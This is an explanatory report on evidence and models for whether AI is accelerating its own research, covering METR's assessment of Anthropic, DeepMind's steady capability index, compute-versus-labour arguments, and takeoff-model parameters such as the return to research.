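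Gao and colleagues plan to close the loop. Their trained Qwen is a good place to start because it is measurably better at training models than it was before. It would first train a successor to be even better at post-training. In the second round, the successor and the original Qwen would each train a new model, using the same computing time and starting weights. If the successor produces the better trainer, the change in weights has made further improvement easier. If the two do equally well, the gains have accumulated without making further improvement easier.

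Both branches would have to exclude worked examples from stronger models. Otherwise those models could supply the gains in every generation, and the loop would appear to sustain itself until it caught up with them.

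## What the record inside AI companies shows

AI companies use each new model to help build the next, so they come closer than any published experiment to a system that builds its own successor. Their record matters most to forecasters, but it is observational. There is no comparison company with the same staff and chips but no help from AI, so every estimate of what AI contributed depends on a guess about what would have happened without it.

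### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Anthropic invited METR to carry out. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR doesn't accept payment for such work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

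METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

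Estimates of how much progress has sped up can depend heavily on where the new trend is assumed to begin. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure is based on very few models, released within about two months.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. At that share, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have risen only to about 1.2.

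Outsiders cannot check METR's 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely partly on METR's judgment. That judgment is more credible because METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

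Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

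### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

A single improvement in how Anthropic trains its models could also produce two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, so a doubling of pace does not show that the pace keeps rising.

OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, suggests that perhaps Anthropic simply got the same gain later. Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability. METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably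 influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers to the acceleration now.

Another possibility is that Mythos was a one-off jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this explanation, but unreleased models kept improving quickly and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

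Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI's contribution could be growing even if progress holds steady at a faster pace. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so if the human workforce and computing power grow at their old rates, AI has to contribute more each month to maintain the new pace. This growing contribution is a kind of feedback, but it may only offset the rising difficulty. The public data cover too short a period to show whether the pace will rise again.

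### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

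In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a large share of progress without making progress faster than it was before. Suppose a company's index used to rise by ten points a year from human work alone. The remaining problems get harder, so the same human effort now yields six points, and AI adds four. AI is responsible for 40% of the gains, but the index still rises by ten points a year. Kavukcuoglu may also have been speaking loosely, or the pace may have changed since the October report. His interview gave no figures, so it is weak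 evidence of acceleration.

DeepMind's report does not contradict METR's either. DeepMind and Anthropic use different indices and periods, and Anthropic may get more research help from its models. If reasoning models explain most of Anthropic's change of pace, there is no reason to expect a company that adopted them at another time to speed up in the same year. But DeepMind's steady index is evidence against the idea that acceleration follows automatically once AI does most of the coding.

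### Why the share of AI-written code says little

AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The Decoder separately reported that Anthropic's share is over 90%. These percentages show how much of the code AI wrote, but not how much useful code was produced or how long it took. Once the share reaches 100%, it can't show any further improvement.

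The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Coding is also only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on coding and half on other work, and each project needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that projects now use more code, or that AI has sped up the other work too.

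Kwa (2026) concludes from standard economic models that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that each line of code is as good and as compact as before. Others at METR disagree. A reader commenting on Kwa's note describes a workplace that can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. AI research could work the same way if good ideas are scarcer than code. In Epoch AI's training-method test, for instance, agents wrote and ran all the experiments but achieved at most a small part of the human method's gain.

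People's estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models, according to Cotra. METR gives tentative reasons to think even the survey's lower figures are too high.

### Computing power and staff

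Computing power and staff have grown along with the use of AI, which is the main obstacle to reading the record as evidence of feedback. Steady growth in either can't explain a faster pace, because the earlier trend already included it. To explain the change, growth in computing power or staff would itself have had to speed up.

Cotra thinks the human workforce is growing at about its old rate. Computing power is harder to assess because it has at least two uses in research, which need to be considered separately. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. But researchers also need computing power for experiments to test their ideas.

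Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second use could account for much of the speed-up. The argument borrows a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI. The same doubling of software progress could then have come about in very different ways, with each input measured against its earlier trend:

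| What happened | Research labour | Compute for experiments | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helped, compute stayed on trend | 3.5 times | 1 times | 2 times |
| AI helped, compute rose with it | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| AI made no difference | 1 times | 4.7 times | 2 times |

Tadepalli thinks the middle row is closest to the truth. If AI doubles what researchers can do, they have twice as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them twice the compute. Labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up. If METR's 80% covers this whole combined effect, AI's own share falls to 44%.

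This argument's weakness is that it infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives. Extra chips cost money, and chips used for experiments can't train the next model or serve customers. If these constraints kept that growth small, AI's share would be closer to METR's figure.

The dispute affects estimates of how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Cotra reasons that software progress must speed up two to three times to double overall progress, because the rest comes from training compute. If labour and experiments matter equally and compute stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times to allow for discoveries getting harder. If compute for experiments rose in step with labour, two to three times would have been enough at the start.

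It also affects what the record shows about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace through extra labour while growth in compute did not accelerate. That would rule out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments stops extra labour from helping much. But if Tadepalli is right, compute for experiments did accelerate, and the record does not show whether a shortage would have limited the gains. Davidson also thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and considers the evidence for a self-accelerating loop moderate ("Still could go either way").

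Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies disclose how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI. Quarterly figures for the compute allocated to experiments alone, going back to 2024, would show which row of the table is closest.

### A list of observations fixed in advance

Because so many explanations are plausible, it helps to know what someone counted as evidence before seeing the data. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a post from January 2026, lists possible signs of a takeoff in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing growth in hardware. The table shows the main items, the weight the post gives each, and the status of each in early December 2026.

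| Observation | Weight | Has it occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supplies near their limits | Strong | No clear case, since companies are still adding computing power |
| Studies show that research labour brings compounding gains | Strong | Not clearly. METR credits AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic, but its reasons are secret |
| A good randomized trial of the effect of research labour | Not stated | No |
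| Work that separates the effects of compute and labour | Not stated | Attempted, but Tadepalli and Davidson make conflicting assumptions about compute |
| Findings from small experiments carry over to large models | Strong | Unsettled. Davidson thinks much progress may depend on methods that emerge only at large scale |
| Companies make up for less compute with talent | Medium | Unclear. Anthropic's recent pace would count only if it still has less compute than its rivals |
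| Automated coders bring large gains | Weak | Probably, though estimates of the size vary widely |
| Companies' internal evaluations show exponentially rising productivity | Weak | Mixed. Anthropic sped up, while Google DeepMind did not |
| Algorithmic progress slows little over the next few years | Weak | Too early to tell |

Most of the strong signals of compounding self-improvement are still missing. The clearest success is in coding, which the post treats as a weak signal, on the view that judgment about which research to pursue will be the main constraint once AI does all the work.

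Randomized trials have proved difficult even for the simpler question of how much AI speeds up software developers. METR (2026) tried randomly forbidding AI use on some tasks, but some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the tasks left in the trial were no longer typical. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning whole teams to an older model for a few months. Those teams would be close to a control group, and comparing them with the other teams would show how much the newer model helps, but not whether that help grows from one generation to the next.

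A commenter on the January post doubts that such observations can reveal much. The commenter argues that a software-only takeoff would depend on some mental ability that people can barely expand but AI systems could, such as learning from far fewer experiments or developing in months theory that would take people a thousand years. Studying returns to human research would then be like studying the years before COVID-19 to learn how fast the virus spreads. If one generation of AI failed to set off a takeoff, that would show only that its own abilities were insufficient, and the next generation might succeed.

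The post's author replies that early in a takeoff, AI systems will probably work much like a large human workforce, with people still managing them. If this extra labour yields too little, a takeoff is less likely to start. The commenter accepts that each failure lowers the probability of a takeoff, but only slowly. By the time that probability is low, so much new hardware may have arrived that any later takeoff would not be software-only.

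The objection weakens a steady record like DeepMind's as evidence against a takeoff, but it doesn't make Anthropic's faster pace stronger evidence for one. If the decisive ability has yet to appear, something else is causing today's speed-up, and we can't infer much from its size about what would happen once that ability appeared.

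## What such measurements could tell models of AI takeoff

Forecasters can't cleanly separate feedback from growth in staff and hardware using the record inside AI companies, so they rely on models in which the strength of feedback is an explicit parameter. An experiment on an agent loop could help estimate part of that parameter. The experiment's usefulness depends on which part it measures and how well the result carries over from one agent to AI research as a whole.

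### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues work out the effects of a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

1. The 1% rise in A raises AI capability by κ per cent.
2. Each 1% of extra capability raises research effort by η per cent. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments.
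3. Each 1% of extra research effort makes A improve λ per cent faster.
4. The higher level of A also affects the speed of improvement directly. The speed would rise by 1%, in step with A, if improvements never got harder to find. It rises by only 1 − β per cent, where β measures how fast they get harder.

Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if these effects raise the speed by more than 1% in total:

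(1 − β) + λ × η × κ > 1.

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ / β) × η × κ > 1.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. A grows at a steady rate only if growing research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. During such a period, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, so we can estimate it from historical data.

This condition covers software only. AI companies can also use revenue from better models to buy more chips and data, and this wider loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so.

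### How far the loop is from the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate κ at about 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if η is above 1/6.5, meaning that each extra ECI unit raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

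The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Evidence from that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold rise over 16 units is about 9% per unit, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

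That 9% may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to people's tasks, which are only part of research. But 9% is an average over 16 units, which can hide a rise. If the value of each unit grew steadily from zero, the latest would be worth about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two of the same researchers, calls the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

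The threshold is just as uncertain as the 9%. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold progress a year across all stages. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that coding agents' share of its research compute grew 100-fold in six months. The fivefold growth used below is an illustration.

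| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Threshold per ECI unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 1.4 | 11% |

In the second row, the same 9% would put the loop above the threshold, so the calibration is weak evidence about whether AI research is above or below it.

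### Whether the loop is five to ten times too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more sceptical and argues that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam cites diminishing returns, the exponentially growing resources needed to keep up the present pace, and the lack of visible acceleration. If the return to research is 1 and κ is 6.5, this range would mean that each ECI unit raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. Over 16 units, that compounds to an uplift of 1.3 to 1.6 times, compared with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported.

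A separate method gives similar numbers. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies divide their research budgets efficiently,

η = γ × S,

where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies. They derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 study. If S were 10%, η would be 1.5% to 3%, which is the range that corresponds to Naam's. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. The value of γ is old, though, and nobody outside the companies knows S.

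An obvious objection to Naam is that averages over past years are weak evidence about a loop that is getting stronger. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published after Naam's essay, partly supports this objection, since it found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) draws on the assessment to argue that a crude form of recursive improvement has already begun. But a faster pace doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, remains agnostic about whether it has, and doubts that the answer matters much in practice because AI is improving so rapidly anyway.

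Forecasters should care about the strength of the loop even if they are sure it is below the threshold of 1, because such a loop can still make a large difference. Let m be the strength of the loop, (λ/β) × η × κ. Growth that comes from people and hardware produces further growth m times as large, which in turn produces growth m² times the original, and so on. With constant m and fixed training compute, the total eventually reaches 1/(1 − m) times the original growth. At a strength of 0.15, feedback adds less than a fifth to the rate of progress. At 0.56, the strength implied by the 9% figure, it more than doubles the rate, and at 0.8 it multiplies it by five.

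### Friction and narrow research

Lambert argues in Interconnects for "lossy self-improvement", in which friction grows as companies add more agents and computing power to the loop, bringing more loss and repetition. One source of loss is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in achieving it without damaging the model's other abilities.

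Losses weaken feedback but don't necessarily keep it below the threshold. In Burtsev's model, they lower χ, the share of a gain in research ability that survives testing and deployment. If half of every gain is lost, the loop has to be twice as strong before losses to reach the threshold. Lambert's prediction of roughly linear progress therefore has to assume that losses grow at least as fast as the agents' abilities. This is plausible if coordination gets much harder with more agents, but better agents might also reduce the losses by checking and combining each other's work.

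### How forecasters estimate the return to research

The central parameter in many takeoff models is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is the same ratio as λ/β, usually with an adjustment for limited computing power. These models assume that AI has fully automated research, so that better software increases the research workforce in proportion. The terms η and κ then drop out, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

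Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises estimates of r for several kinds of software. Good data are rare, but computer chess has them because the developers of the program Stockfish estimate how much each update improves its playing strength.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it step by step.

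| Adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable, which they count as twice the gain | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better harnesses | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger hardware to develop algorithms for | 1.7 |
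| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a direct estimate from the history of research. The others mix evidence with judgment, and small changes to them would alter the conclusion. For example, Davidson and Houlden double r to account for gains in capability. The factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the final figure to about 1.0. They use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60% that progress initially accelerates.

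Davidson and Houlden also estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Most of this speed comes from another assumption, that full automation immediately makes software progress about eight times as fast. After that, progress accelerates only slightly at their median values, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 3% less time than the last. Even an accurate measurement of r would therefore leave much of this forecast uncertain. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

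It is also uncertain whether research effort caused the historical gains. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, an online discussion of an earlier report that Davidson and Houlden build on, quotes Tamay Besiroglu's observation that software has progressed at a similar rate to hardware growth in several fields. If better hardware drives much of the progress in software, estimates that credit all of it to researchers are too high.

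### Computing power as a bottleneck

If AI systems do all the research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the stock of chips for experiments. The effect on research progress depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The table shows what happens in a standard model if research labour grows 100-fold, computing power for experiments stays the same, and the two inputs initially matter equally.

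| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort grows by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

In the first row, research effort could never more than double, even with infinitely many researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume the middle row.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity by fitting two versions of the model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a company can run fewer useful experiments than one would estimate from its number of chips.

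This uncertainty matters even under the middle assumption, in which Davidson and Houlden give labour and experiments equal weight. If both had grown equally fast in the past, stopping the growth in experiments would halve r, from 4 to 2, and the later adjustments would bring it down to about 0.8. They cut r only to 3, partly because the most important experiments are nearly as large as the leading models, and the number of those that a company can afford has not grown. Whether r ends up above 1 can depend on the size of this cut.

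### Estimating r from an agent loop

An agent loop could provide a cleaner estimate of r because researchers can record all the effort that goes into it. But r describes doublings of efficiency, while benchmark scores are percentages of tasks solved. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost per solved task. If an attempt costs $1 and the agent succeeds 20% of the time, a solved task costs $5. If the success rate rises to 40% and an attempt still costs $1, a solved task costs $2.50, so efficiency has doubled.

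The next step is to compare the effort needed for successive doublings. If each takes f times as much effort as the last, cumulative effort also comes to grow by a factor of f per doubling, so

r = ln 2 / ln f.

In these invented examples, the effort for the first doubling is 100 units.

| | Improvements get harder slowly | Improvements get harder quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Effort for the first three doublings | 100, 160, 256 | 100, 300, 900 |
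| f | 1.6 | 3 |
| r | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| Time per doubling, if effective effort doubles each time | 0.8 times the last | 1.5 times the last |

The bottom row assumes that the improver benefits fully from the new efficiency, so the same budget covers twice as much improvement work after each doubling. In the left-hand column, each doubling needs 1.6 times as much work as the one before, but the work goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.8 times as long. The break-even point is f = 2, where r = 1.

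The pace changes less if extra effort speeds up progress less than proportionally. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is that doubling parallel labour speeds up progress by only about 23%. Under that assumption, the two factors in the bottom row become about 0.94 and 1.13, so progress still accelerates in one case and slows in the other, but much more gradually.

Researchers should measure f with a frozen improver, as in the imp@k test. Otherwise, the improver's growing skill would hide the growing difficulty. In the left-hand example, an improver whose skill doubled each time would use 100, 80 and 64 units, a ratio of 0.8 between steps. Putting 0.8 into the formula would give a negative r, which makes no sense.

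A success rate that starts at 20% can contribute at most 2.3 doublings before it reaches 100%, so any further doublings must come from attempts that use fewer resources or from harder tasks. The estimate of r is sensitive to noise. If the effort measured for each doubling typically varies by 30% between runs, a single pair of measurements with a true f of 1.6 could easily give an r of 0.8 or 14. Telling an f of 1.6 from the break-even value of 2 would take roughly 28 repeats.

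### A real case with two very different answers

The closest existing data come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) estimates how much human labour went into it, using interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of how long each contribution took. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026, with labour worth about $250,000.

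The early records cost about $50,000 of labour in total, or about $200 for each 1% gain in speed. Later records cost about $2,500 per 1%, and that cost stayed roughly constant while speed more than doubled. METR infers that β was close to zero in this later period, meaning that improvements were not getting harder to find. Since r is λ/β, r would be very large.

Applying the definition of r to cumulative labour gives a very different value, about 0.5, because cumulative labour grew from $50,000 to $250,000 (2.3 doublings) during the later stretch while speed doubled 1.2 times. But the early contributors mostly imported techniques that other researchers had developed, and the $50,000 leaves out the cost of developing them. If the relevant earlier work was worth $1 million, the later $200,000 added only a fifth to it, and r would be about 4.6. The same problem would affect an agent loop, because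 a frozen model starts with decades of human research in its weights.

METR also ran six AI models on the speedrun, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. Retesting showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, while the apparent gains from two older models were noise. Human labour worth $3,300 would have achieved as much as Opus 4.8, so people were cheaper at larger budgets. A gain of 1.5% is about one forty-seventh of a doubling, far too little to estimate f. Agents have since made larger gains on related contests. In Prime Intellect's project, for example, they made training more efficient by about a third of a doubling, though people set up the project and chose its goal.

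*An apple picking model for AI R&D* suggests that such plateaus occur because agents can find only the easy improvements, the "low-hanging apples", so they beat people at small budgets and then run out of them. In one example, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training over two days and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of 11%. If this explanation is right, f measured with one frozen agent would exaggerate how fast research gets harder, because a better agent could find improvements that the first one couldn't.

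### Growth spurts

Even an accurate r for a harness would describe only one component of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show how rapid progress in one component can produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose a system has two necessary processes that initially cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them.

| Efficiency of the improved process | Efficiency of the whole system | Gain from the latest doubling |
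|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 16 | 1.88 | 6% |

The whole system can never become more than twice as efficient, because the other process still uses as many resources as before. Someone who measured only the improved process might find an r well above 1 and conclude that progress would keep accelerating. It would do so only if AI also started improving the process that had become the bottleneck.

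Some components also have little room to improve. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. Many individual advances in language models have been small too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a two- to threefold efficiency gain to mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word, and a combined gain of less than 1.5 times to five other well-known changes. But limits on individual components don't necessarily stop overall progress, because researchers keep finding new components to improve.

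A spurt can have lasting effects. In one of Burtsev's simulations, feedback rises slightly above the threshold and soon falls below it again, but AI still reaches human-level capability after about 13 years instead of 24. This simulation also uses assumed parameters.

### When narrow gains do not become broad ones

The condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate includes only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and not the broad capabilities that determine AI's economic value. AI could therefore improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and optimization, where answers are easy to check, while improving slowly at work that depends on scarce data or on judgments that are hard to check.

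A harness experiment usually measures something even narrower, such as the cost of repairing Python projects. Progress there helps AI research only if research depends on the same skill. But a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Measuring r on one benchmark doesn't show how likely such a discovery is.

The scale of training raises a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for large training runs and about 1.5 a year for small ones. If new algorithms help mainly in large training runs, software progress will slow when hardware stops growing. But researchers may have developed such algorithms because hardware kept growing, and they might find better small-scale methods if it stopped.

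### How quickly the loop can turn

A takeoff forecast also needs an estimate of how long each cycle of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the cycle time rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, growth may still be faster than exponential. In Burtsev's model, if each gain produces two more of the same size and each cycle takes half a year, the gain's effects can grow at most fourfold in a year, however much research effort a company adds.

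*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines how many researchers can usefully work at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers can all contribute only if there is enough useful work to do in parallel. Most takeoff models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. If the capacity to divide and coordinate work grows too slowly, automation could cause a one-time increase in the growth rate rather than a continuing one, even where estimates of r from historical data are above 1.

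Measurements at a single company can also miss feedback between companies. Suppose each of two companies turns a gain in research ability into a further gain 0.6 times as large for itself and 0.5 times as large for its rival. Alone, each company's successive gains would shrink, but across both companies each gain leads to further gains totaling 1.1 times its size, so the gains compound. Burtsev derives this possibility for networks of any size.

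### Experiments and data that would help

More historical analysis is unlikely to resolve these disagreements. Counts of papers or staff leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, and records of software progress often give only an average growth rate over several years. The models also have to extrapolate from workforces that grew a few-fold a year to ones that might grow a thousandfold. Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can choose the inputs and measure them directly.

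Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Human teams would be expensive, but AI agents could supply the labour. One group might get four times as many agents, another four times the computing power for experiments, and a third both. If extra agents help only when they also get extra computing power, labour can't easily replace experiments. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether this bottleneck gets worse with scale, though only the leading companies can afford to test the largest models.

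Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Comparing groups that start from the same point shows how much extra agents duplicate each other's work, separately from how fast the problem gets harder. Combined with an estimate of f from successive doublings, this comparison would give the two quantities that, in Davidson and Houlden's model, determine how quickly a fully automated loop speeds up or slows down before it nears the limits of software.

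Other numbers can come only from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish three kinds of data above all:

- How fast their algorithms are improving, which outsiders could estimate if they knew how much computation went into training each model since 2024.
- How they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers.
- How much AI contributes directly, such as the share of technical advances that it produces.

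A cheap alternative to an experiment would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Managers may guess badly, but they are the people who make these trade-offs.

The most useful figure may be the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. If that share were 40% rather than 10%, the spending method would imply that each ECI unit adds 6% to 12% to research effort, a range that includes the 9% estimated from engineers' reports.
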